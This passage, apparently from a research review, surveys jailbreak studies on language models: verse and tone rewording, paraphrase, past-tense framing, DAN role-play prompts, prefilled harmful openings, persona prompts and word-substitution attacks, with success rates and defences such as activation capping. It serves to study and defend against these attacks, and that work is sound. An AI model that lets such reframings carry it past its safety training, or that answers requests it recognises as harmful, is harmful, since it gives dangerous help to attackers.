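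| Provider | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Poems raised the attack success rate on every provider's models. Even on OpenAI's models, poems worked about five times as often as prose, although the rate stayed low.

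Three openly available models judged the responses, and a response counted as unsafe if at least two of them labelled it unsafe. Their instructions counted any compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, not only practical help with a harmful act. People labelled 600 of the responses and largely agreed with the judges. All three judges were also among the 25 models tested, so each judged its own answers, though it could not decide the result alone.

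Bisconti and colleagues found that in some model families the smaller models resisted better. The three GPT-5 models complied with 6.1%, 3.7% and 1.5% of the converted poems, from the largest to the smallest. One explanation they consider is that small models fail to work out what a metaphor refers to. That would fit the coverage view, since a wording can't get past a model's safety training if the model can't understand it. But the pattern reverses in OpenAI's two open models, where the 20-billion-parameter model complied with 23.3% of the poems and the 120-billion-parameter model with 8.9%.

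Changing a request's tone is subtler than turning it into verse. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful requests in 11 tones, from polite and fearful to scolding and threatening, and sent them to 16 models. On HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, the rewriting raised the attack success rate on a small Llama model from 7% to 64.5%, the largest increase among the 16 models.

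Such figures probably count a request as successful if any of its 11 versions works. Averaged over the 16 models, the rewritten HarmBench requests had a success rate of 36%, but no single tone exceeded 14%, and the original wording averaged about 10%. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from having 11 tries. Curious, fearful and compassionate requests succeeded in 12% to 14% of attempts, while threatening, scolding and passive-aggressive ones succeeded in less than 3%, well below the original wording. Fear and compassion also give the model a reason to help, so these tones are partly a form of persuasion.

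### Ordinary paraphrases

On average, plain paraphrases work hardly any better than the original requests. If safety training covered only a narrow range of wordings, they too should work much better.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, made the largest comparison. They took harmful requests from HarmBench and WildGuardMix and replaced the words that made them harmful with placeholders. They translated the resulting sentence frames into dozens of languages, added two paraphrases of each frame, and filled the placeholders with various harmful terms. The table compares the success rates of the main wording and the paraphrases on seven open models, pooled over all languages.

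| Model | WildGuardMix, main | WildGuardMix, paraphrased | HarmBench, main | HarmBench, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5% | 3.6% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.1% | 6.1% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 9.3% | 10.9% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 9.3% | 11.2% | 13.9% | 13.3% |
| Apertus-70B | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

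The paraphrased WildGuardMix requests succeeded slightly more often than the originals on every model, by at most 3.7 percentage points, while the paraphrased HarmBench requests mostly succeeded less often. Neuwinger and colleagues think the format of the requests explains the difference. A HarmBench request is a single direct sentence, which a paraphrase mostly restates. The WildGuardMix requests are long and already contain adversarial framing, so a paraphrase can change the framing too.

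The main wording in this test is itself a reworked frame, usually in translation, so safety training may have covered it no better than the paraphrases. The test therefore does not quite compare familiar wordings with unfamiliar ones. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared the original English wording of 370 requests with four other forms: a paraphrase made by translating the request into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question.

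The paraphrases raised the share of unsafe answers on GPT-4o from 5.4% to 7.0% and lowered it on the other four models. Across all 20 comparisons between a new form and the original, only six differences were statistically significant. Five were decreases, and the other was an increase from 7.6% to 13.5% for Chinese translations on GPT-4o mini.

These averages don't show how responses to individual requests changed. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the 370 requests got a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one of the other forms. Chance variation between runs does not seem to explain this. When the researchers sent each request in its original wording to two of the models five times, no request that got a safe response the first time got an unsafe one later.

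Safety training therefore seems to leave small gaps scattered among ordinary wordings, rather than failing as soon as a request departs from a standard form. A single rewording is unlikely to hit a gap, but an attacker can try many. Neuwinger and colleagues used roughly 870 versions of each HarmBench request, in 60 languages. Olmo refused all 200 requests in their original English wording but complied with at least one version of each. Qwen3.5-27B, the most resistant model on this collection, did so for 42% of the requests it had originally refused. The versions differ in language and in the harmful terms as well as in phrasing, so paraphrase alone accounts for only some of these failures.

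### What a change of genre adds

Verse succeeds much more often than a plain paraphrase, which usually leaves a direct request as a direct request with much the same vocabulary. A poem replaces many of the words, makes the text longer, and gives it a form that people seldom use when they want instructions. The harmless sample that Bisconti and colleagues printed is a six-line poem about a baker's oven, and only the last two lines ask how to make a layer cake.

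Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, tried to find out which of these changes matters. They studied Qwen3-14B, an open model that complied with 10.4% of the AILuminate prompts in prose and 46.9% in verse. This does not independently confirm the earlier result, because the two teams overlap and used the same three judges.

The team took 30 pairs of prose and verse prompts and changed one feature at a time, removing it from poems that had worked and adding it to prose that had not. The features included alliteration, rhyme, metre, word order and imagery. On average, changing one feature altered the outcome in about 16% of cases, so no single device explains the effect. Removing rhyme led the model to refuse five of the 30 poems. Adding rhyme to the prose versions made seven of them succeed, but in all seven the researchers had to replace an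 openly harmful word with a milder synonym to make the rhyme.

They then tested vocabulary directly by moving the openly harmful words from the prose into the poems. This changed the outcomes, while exchanging fairly neutral words did not. This agrees with the past-tense results, where rephrasing worked least well on requests full of conspicuous words. If the pattern holds more widely, part of what looks like a failure to cover poetry is a failure to refuse when certain words are missing. Earlier classifiers similarly depended on a few important words.

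Vocabulary probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the effect grew as several irregularities accumulated. The researchers also recorded how the model distributed its attention over the prompt while it wrote its answer. A simple classifier using these patterns could tell verse from prose almost perfectly, but it was much worse at predicting whether a given poem would succeed. The model therefore processes verse differently from prose, but that difference alone doesn't determine whether it refuses. The evidence comes from one model and, for the individual devices, from only 30 pairs of prompts.

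In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a follow-up from Icaro Lab, Sorokoletova and colleagues report that folk tales worked slightly better than poems, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on anything specific to verse. The lab withholds its prompts and the models' responses, and decides case by case who may see more. This caution is understandable, but it prevents other researchers from checking how far the rewritten requests kept their original meaning.

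That question also affects the past-tense attack, because changing the tense slightly changes the request. Someone who asks how to bake sourdough bread wants instructions, while a few sentences of history would be a good answer to someone who asks how people baked it in the nineteenth century. Refusing all questions about the history of a dangerous subject would be over-refusal, so the mistake in answering one is often giving too much practical detail. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two early OpenAI reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, gave less specific information even when the attack worked.

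The most successful rewordings, which use verse, the past tense or an anxious tone, change what kind of text the request appears to be or why someone might be sending it. Plain paraphrase does neither, so its low success rates are weak evidence about how well these rewordings work, and vice versa.

### Unfamiliar wordings that models refuse

The coverage view explains why an unfamiliar wording might get past safety training, but it doesn't predict which ones will. Models refuse many unfamiliar wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, gave unsafe answers to 2.3% of the prose prompts in the poetry study and only 0.6% of the poems. Anthropic may have included verse in its safety training, the model may not have understood the poems, or it may have learned a more general way to recognise harmful requests. Outsiders can't tell which, because they can't see the training examples.

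Translation and changes of tense pose a harder problem for this view. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that common forms of safety training tend to carry over to other languages but failed to carry over to the past tense. Translation changes every word of a request, while a change of tense leaves most of them alone, so translation should be the better attack by any simple measure of how different two texts look.

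The number of safety examples in a language also doesn't reliably predict how well a model refuses in it. Open safety data is mostly in English, and Neuwinger and colleagues found that several models were weaker at refusing in other languages. But Llama-3.3-70B complied with 13.0% of the HarmBench requests in their original English wording and only 5.3% of the translated versions. When the team retrained several models on safety examples in 44 languages, refusals improved nearly as much in languages outside that set as in those it included, which suggests that safety training can generalise far beyond the wordings it contains.

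Unfamiliar wording can also make a model more cautious. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe answers to 18.9% of the original requests but only 6.8% of those rephrased as indirect questions. The researchers also reworded 250 harmless prompts in the same ways. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of these prompts were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other form. Rewording a harmless prompt should not produce new refusals if refusal simply faded outside the wordings that safety training covered.

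Supporters of the view can reply that coverage depends on meaning as the model represents it, not on how similar two texts look. A French translation might then lie close to its English original, while the same request rephrased as a question about history lies further away. On GPT-4o, future-tense questions succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 88% for past-tense ones. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 5% and 53%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations for this gap that bear on the reply. The safety examples may have contained more requests about future or hypothetical acts, which would be a matter of coverage. Or the models may treat a question about the past as less dangerous than one about the future, which would be a response to a difference in meaning.

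Results from the two reasoning models give some support to the second explanation. According to summaries of their intermediate steps, the models often recognized that a past-tense request might be harmful, then answered it anyway because it was about history. A gap in training coverage could still explain why the historical framing worked, but the requests were not wholly unlike those the models had learned to refuse.

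Without an independent measure of distance, the coverage view can explain any result, because the only way to tell whether a wording was close enough to the safety training is to see whether the attack failed. In a stricter test, researchers would take a model whose safety examples are public and predict, before any attack, which rewordings are too far from those examples. The retraining experiment with the past tense comes closest, since the researchers knew exactly which examples they had added. It showed that more examples can close a particular gap, but not why GPT-3.5 Turbo had that gap.

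## Role-play, and the view that other instructions override refusal

When the bookshop's customer asks the assistant to play the retired inspector, the assistant may well recognise this as a request for the ending. But it has also learned to follow instructions, continue a text in the same style, and keep a character consistent, and the scene wouldn't work if the inspector refused to discuss his own case. According to the hypothesis of competing objectives, these tendencies can outweigh the tendency to refuse.

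Supporters of this view can point out that refusal goes against much of what a model has learned. Its pretraining texts include many novels and plays in which characters say things their authors never would, and later training rewards the model for doing what users ask. An attacker might therefore succeed without changing the request, by adding pressure to answer it. Role-play prompts test this only roughly because they are also unfamiliar text, so the coverage view could also explain their success. Cleaner tests keep the request the same and change how the answer begins or the model's internal state.

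### "Do Anything Now" prompts in 2023

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began sharing prompts that told it to play a character without rules. The best known was "Do Anything Now", or DAN. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts for their paper *Do Anything Now*, drawing on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets up to December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from the labels users had given them.

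The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. Of these, 632 posted only one, but 28 kept revising and sharing prompts for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 prompts over 250 days.

Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts by textual similarity into 131 families, only 11 of which had at least nine members. In the DAN family, the character is a version of ChatGPT that has escaped its restrictions. Other families use an amoral adviser, a pair of characters who contradict each other, or a fictional world. Many also claim special permissions or tell the model to disregard earlier instructions, so the collection doesn't isolate the effect of role-play. The 11 large families lasted 208 days on average, while the smaller ones lasted 42. The DAN family circulated from January to October 2023.

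The researchers then combined five prompts from each large family with 390 questions that models were not supposed to answer under OpenAI's rules, and asked each question five times. The table gives the attack success rates for three versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version | Question alone | Average jailbreak prompt | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
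| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the questions included legal opinions, financial advice and political campaigning, which the models often answered anyway. With the average prompt, the March version's rate rose from 5.3% to 51.7% for questions about illegal activity, but fell from 96.7% to 89.6% for political campaigning. Staying in character can also cause a refusal. In one case, the model had taken on a character with a single, unrelated purpose, and declined to write campaign emails because they didn't serve that purpose.

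OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard by November, but it doesn't seem to have made the model better at handling role-play. The new version refused even to say what 1 + 1 is when the question came with a prompt that no longer worked. Random typing errors in 10% of the words raised the success rate of the most effective prompt from 47.7% to 85.7%. The safeguard probably recognised the wording of well-known prompts, so it had the same gaps that rephrasing attacks exploit.

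### A mixture of characters

Describing a character in a prompt can change what a model will write. One theory is that the model is a mixture of many possible characters learned in pretraining. Safety training gives most of the probability to a helpful assistant but doesn't remove the other characters. The prompt is evidence about who is writing, so describing a different character shifts probability toward that character.

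Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a theorem. Let $P_-(s)$ be the probability that an unwanted character would produce the text *s*, and $P_+(s)$ the probability that the rest of the mixture would. If the unwanted character starts with a weight of α, the model as a whole assigns the text the probability

$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)P_+(s).$$

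Now suppose *s* is the prompt. The share of this sum that comes from the first term is the unwanted character's new weight, and it determines how much that character contributes to the next sentence. Dividing the first term by the second gives the new odds:

$$\text{odds after } s = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. If each sentence of the prompt is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to come from the unwanted character as from the rest, the factors multiply, and after *n* sentences

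$$\text{odds} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta n}, \qquad\text{which reaches 1 when}\qquad n = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

For example, if β is 1, each sentence multiplies the unwanted character's odds by *e*, or about 2.72. Odds that start at 1 to 999 become even after ln 999 ≈ 6.9 sentences.

| Sentences | Odds of the unwanted character | Its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
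| 3 | 20 to 999 | 2% |
| 7 | 1,097 to 999 | 52% |
| 10 | 22,026 to 999 | 96% |

Each sentence adds the same amount of evidence, but the model would seem unaffected at first and then change abruptly. If the character were ten times rarer at the outset, the prompt would need only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 more sentences to have the same effect.

The theorem itself concerns average behaviour. It gives every sentence a score from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and assumes that the unwanted character's average score is at most some negative number γ. Then there is a prompt that lowers the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, with a length of

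$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences. With the numbers above and an ε of 0.1, that comes to about 11 sentences. Some shorter prompt might also work. Training that makes a behaviour rare without eliminating it therefore can't rule out such a prompt, if the assumptions hold. The researchers derived similar results for other settings. A protective instruction placed before the conversation raises the required length roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals also count as evidence for the well-behaved characters, so the attacker has to supply more text.

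Nobody knows how to extract the unwanted character from a model, so to test the theory, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model to express disagreeable views and used its sentences as prompts for the original. The original turned disagreeable after about three sentences, as the fitted formula predicted. A standard protective instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. Across their experiments, plausible values of β ran from 5 to 20, so a single sentence would multiply the odds by at least 148. For a base model without safety training, β was about a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinctive, and so easier to evoke. The test covered expressed opinions, not help with harmful acts.

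### Where real models may depart from the theory

The mixture formula assumes very little, since any probability distribution can be split into two parts. The theorem also requires one part to have a weight above zero and to behave badly on average after every possible prompt. A real model may contain no part that behaves badly so consistently. The model might write a convincing villain for a page and still drop the role when a user asks for something dangerous.

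The theory also assumes that each sentence adds evidence at a steady rate. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fits models' behaviour better with a formula in which the logarithm of the odds grows as a power of the context's length. If that power were one half, the character in the example above would need about 48 sentences to reach even odds, not seven. Wolf and colleagues show that a version of their result still holds when the evidence per sentence declines this way, so the decline affects the required prompt length more than the conclusion.

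A more serious problem is that the formula treats everything in the prompt as evidence about who will write the answer. Chat models are given markers that separate the user's text from their own, and they can learn in training that a polite reply often follows a villainous message. In the theory's terms, such a message would be about as likely under the well-behaved part of the mixture as under the unwanted part, so β would be close to zero and the message would barely change the odds.

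Role-play prompts fit the theorem less closely than prompts with many examples of the unwanted behaviour. The theorem's prompts are samples of what the character would write, whereas a role-play prompt usually describes the character. One vivid description might have more effect than pages of vague text, which could explain why Shen and colleagues found only a weak link between a prompt's length and its success (a correlation of 0.16, not statistically significant). The theorem also covers only the model itself, so a developer can still block a harmful answer with a separate filter.

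### Refusal in the opening words

The way a model continues after the first few words of an answer is also evidence of competition between tendencies. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, sent 330 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made each of its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers dropped to 2.1%. For a base version of Google's Gemma, it dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had learned from ordinary text that such an apology leads to a refusal, so safety training only had to supply the opening.

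It seems to have done little more. Qi and colleagues compared each chat model's next-word probabilities with those of its base version at every position of a harmful answer. The two differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. A simple decomposition shows how training can stop there. If *x* is the request, $h_1$ the first token of a harmful answer and $h_{>1}$ the rest, then

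$$P(h\mid x) = P(h_1\mid x)\times P(h_{>1}\mid x, h_1).$$

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the chance that the model starts one. The chance that it continues a harmful answer once started stays high, so the model is likely to comply if anything gets it past the opening. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and when they supplied 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

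The model refuses identically worded requests when it chooses its own opening, so gaps in the requests its training covered can't explain this result. Evidently, its tendency to keep a text consistent outweighed its tendency to refuse. Something similar might happen in role-play, since a character's first line seldom sounds like a stock apology, and Wei and colleagues had found that merely telling GPT-4 to open enthusiastically made it comply more often. However, Qi and colleagues did not test role-play attacks.

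To test a remedy, they retrained the Llama model on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training samples, the answer started harmfully and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other behaviour.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
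| Suffix attack | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed settings for choosing words at random | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Safety training had covered the requests but not answers that go wrong and need correcting. Adding such answers largely removed the weakness, though the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. This result makes the two explanations harder to separate, because it suggests that how strongly one tendency outweighs another depends partly on the examples the model learned from.

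Later work explains why ordinary training misses those cases. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the rest of a refusal is easy to predict once it has begun, so the model learns little from the later words. It also argues that harmful text inserted in the middle of an answer can cause the same failure, so protecting only the opening would not be enough. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the problem to a training signal that is strong at early positions and weak at later ones.

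Better training can reduce the problem but has not eliminated it. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, and trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before it replies. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that teaching examples in stages made a model suppress unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), internal signs of harmfulness became easier to detect as a harmful answer went on, especially at the formatting tokens that normally open the model's turn. This fits the idea that a model can detect that its answer is harmful and still continue it.

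### Finding the Assistant inside a model

The mixture theory leaves open where in a model the characters might be. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for them in three open chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). For each of 275 roles, from reviewer and lawyer to ghost and leviathan, they wrote five versions of a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model answered the same 240 questions under each version, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged how fully each answer expressed the role.

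For each role, the researchers averaged the representations of all the words in the suitable answers, mostly at a middle layer, to get a single point. They did the same for answers given as the ordinary Assistant. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters such as the bard to roles such as the reviewer and consultant. The ordinary Assistant was near the reviewer and consultant end of this direction, but near the middle of the others.

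To measure this difference directly, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as

$$v = \bar{a} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R} r_j,$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average representation of the ordinary Assistant and $r_1$ to $r_R$ are the points for the roles that the model fully played. The construction resembles that of the refusal direction, but it contrasts characters instead of harmful and harmless requests. How far a representation lies along *v* shows how much the model is behaving like its usual Assistant.

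Much of the axis seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers pushed two base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Safety training and other later stages appear to build on characters learned in pretraining.

Moving a model along the axis also changes who it claims to be. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When moved away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Moving models further in that direction made them sound mystical or theatrical.

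### What role-play prompts do to the model's position

Lu and colleagues tested jailbreaks using 1,100 pairs of a harmful question and a character likely to answer it. The three models gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions without the character, and to 65.3% to 88.5% with it. Pushing the models towards the Assistant character made harmful answers much rarer with the same prompts. This is good causal evidence that the model's character, and not only the wording of the prompt, affects compliance. The models then seldom refused outright. More often they gave a harmless answer, such as suggesting a boycott where the original character would have recommended sabotage.

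In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Its position moved far from the Assistant as it answered unethical questions. Several ordinary requests for explanations then brought its position back, and Qwen refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs.

A separate experiment measured how well the position predicts harm. The models first answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles, then received a harmful question. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models that had stayed near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but demons did more harm. Moving away from the Assistant seems to make harmful behaviour possible, while the particular character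 influences whether it occurs.

Models also drift along the axis without any attack. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message predicted the model's position well, but not how far it had moved since its previous answer. This fits poorly with a simple mixture in which evidence accumulates evenly over a conversation, though each message also depends on what came before.

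Models can drift even when the subject is coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 leading models from ten organisations through much longer coding sessions and found that some drifted considerably, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Some models drifted almost at once, and one hardly drifted at all. Some reasoning models drifted a lot and others only a little.

### Activation capping

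If a model becomes riskier as it moves away from the Assistant, a developer could try to stop it from moving too far. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping. Let *h* be the representation at some layer, *v* the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ a chosen minimum. The method replaces *h* with

$$h - v\cdot\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big),$$

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of *h* along the axis. Suppose τ is 10. If the position is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 4, the minimum is −6, and the formula adds 6 units of *v* to bring the position up to 10. Only the component along the axis changes, and only when it is too low.

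The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their role-play data, which was close to the average position of the ordinary Assistant. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and slightly better on some.

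That is a large reduction, but over 40% of the harmful responses remain. If the rates before capping were between 65% and 89%, as above, about a quarter to a little over a third of these attacks would still succeed. The researchers also used results from these tests to choose the layers and the threshold, so performance on new attacks could be worse. They note that their models were not among the most capable and that none was using written reasoning.

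Two other studies help clarify what the axis captures. *Many Are My Names* (2026) identifies internal features that move a model between the Assistant and a role. Most of these were nearly inactive when the model acted as the Assistant, more active in role-play and most active when it told a story. Role-play may therefore use some of the same mechanisms as writing fiction, as one would expect if the model treats its character as someone in a text. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) capped Qwen only while it was writing its own answers. This kept the answers close to the Assistant but barely changed the positions recorded during the user's messages. In that one conversation, the axis seemed to describe the user while the model was reading, and the model's own character only while it was writing.

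Capping doesn't control everything a model has learned, either. *Social Priors* (2026) retrained Qwen3-32B on different descriptions of how AI users behave, which shifted it away from the Assistant. Capping didn't change the model's tendency to endorse the world described in its training. The axis may also fit some languages less well than others. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* found that directions for the Assistant had an average cosine similarity with the English axis of 0.73 in languages with plentiful training text and 0.60 in languages with little. A cap calibrated in English might protect speakers of those languages less well, though the comparison doesn't test this.

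### Persona prompts without harmful answers

A persona can almost eliminate a model's refusals without making it produce much forbidden content. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find personas that made models refuse less. They used a program to count refusals and GPT-4o mini to judge whether the answers were harmful. AdvBench and TrustLLM are two collections of harmful requests.

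| Model and requests | Refusals, no persona | Refusals, persona | Harmful answers, no persona | Harmful answers, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 99.2% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, TrustLLM | 90.9% | 2.2% | 25.7% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, AdvBench | 98.7% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, TrustLLM | 84.8% | 3.4% | 22.5% | 28.8% |

On AdvBench, GPT-4o stopped refusing outright but still avoided giving harmful help, usually by deflecting the request. If its safety had consisted only of a stock refusal at the start of its answers, removing that refusal should have produced far more harmful answers. But the personas did weaken some other protection. Adding a persona to a persuasion-based attack on GPT-4o raised its success rate on AdvBench requests from 54.6% to 71.2%.

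The characters used by Lu and colleagues led to harmful answers most of the time. The results may differ because those characters had a motive to help with the particular kind of harm requested, while the personas in the search had no connection to any specific request. The models and judges also differed, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't isolate the effect of motive.

Susceptibility to personas varies widely between models too. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, gave eight models a personality through the system prompt and tried to reverse it through user messages. They measured the change with standard personality questionnaires, where 0% meant no shift and 100% meant the largest possible shift, so their results don't show whether the models would help with anything harmful. On one questionnaire, a DAN-style role-play prompt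 shifted GPT-4o by 0%, Claude 3.5 Haiku by 32%, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini by 74% and DeepSeek-V3 by 92%. Yet GPT-4o shifted by 90% when the user's message contained a series of questions answered in the opposite personality, so it had apparently learned to resist a well-known kind of prompt without developing a stable personality.

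## Context manipulation, and the view that surrounding text changes meaning

In a role-play attack, the user gives the model a character. Other context attacks instead change what the words of the request refer to, or what kind of exchange the request seems to belong to. According to the view that surrounding text changes meaning, these changes keep the model from representing the request as one it learned to refuse.

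The best argument for the view is based on how models normally use context. They adjust each word's representation to the preceding text, and they can also pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. After a list of English words with their French translations, a model will translate the next English word without any change to its weights or any instruction to translate. A prompt can therefore redefine a word, establish a pattern of answers, or make a request look like the next ordinary step in a conversation. If refusal depends on how the model represents a request, any of these could prevent refusal, even when safety training covered the request and no other instruction conflicts with refusing.

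### Redefining a word

Suppose someone writes "The soloist's carrot went out of tune during the concerto" and "She tucked the carrot under her chin and picked up the bow", then asks how to tune a carrot. A reader takes "carrot" to mean "violin" and answers with advice about pegs and strings. Models can do the same. In *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT fifteen sentences with "zebra" in place of "cake", and when they then asked for a tutorial on making a zebra, it wrote a cake recipe.

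An attack replaces the word that makes a request harmful with a harmless one. The researchers used two tools to follow the substitute through the layers of a model. The logit lens converts a representation from an intermediate layer into next-word probabilities, a step the model normally performs only after the last layer. Patchscopes inserts the representation into a second prompt that gets the model to repeat words, and shows which word the model produces.

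The team used Patchscopes on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, averaging the results for 29 harmful requests, each preceded by ten sentences of context. Patchscopes mostly decoded the substitute as itself in the early layers, and increasingly as the original word in later layers. The logit lens showed the same pattern with more noise on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and failed on a small one. On the large model, the original word appeared at about layer 40 in the position just before the substitute, and only at about layer 55 in the substitute's own position. The lens treats each representation as a prediction of the next word, so the model was apparently predicting the original word at the earlier position, although the prompt never contained it.

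Yona and colleagues offer two explanations of why this gets past refusal, one of which is timing. In the small Llama model, the refusal direction works best at layer 12, where the substitute still has its ordinary meaning. If the model checks for harm at about that depth, the harmful meaning appears too late to be caught. They compare this to a software bug in which a program checks a value, but the value changes before the program uses it.

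The other explanation is that the representation contains both meanings, with enough of the harmful one to shape the answer but too little to trigger a refusal. The zebra recipe may be a harmless example of such a mixture, because it was for a cake with chocolate and vanilla stripes. But striped "zebra cakes" exist, so the model may just have known the name.

The effect of adding more context sentences favours the second explanation. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest models failed to pick up the new meaning and answered about the literal word. Larger models needed fewer sentences, and the 27-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers after just one. Beyond a certain number, extra sentences made the larger models refuse more often. If each sentence strengthens the hidden meaning, that meaning could eventually become strong enough to trigger refusal. The timing explanation could account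 for the increase in refusals only if extra sentences moved the change of meaning into earlier layers, which researchers could check by repeating the measurements with prompts of different lengths.

The evidence for the timing explanation is also incomplete. The attack had worked on all 29 requests, so the measurements don't show whether the meaning changes earlier in requests that the model refuses. Layer 12 is also where researchers can best control refusal from outside, but the model may still be able to detect harm in later layers.

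The main test used requests from AdvBench, simplified so that each contained one harmful idea. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it was. The percentages here are averages of those scores, so they aren't quite the share of attempts that succeeded. With one sentence of context, the attack scored 74% on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 28% for direct requests. It scored 31% on GPT-4o, 16% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on OpenAI's o1, all now superseded.

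The Llama result is well above the average success rate for existing attacks of this kind, which *ICO* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 37.5%. One reason these attacks fail is that the context often doesn't convey the hidden meaning. The researchers wrote ten random contexts for each of 120 requests and asked four models, including GPT-5.4 Nano and DeepSeek V4-Flash, what each disguised request meant. Depending on the model, only 20.5% to 32% of the contexts conveyed the full meaning, and 33% to 42% conveyed no harmful meaning.

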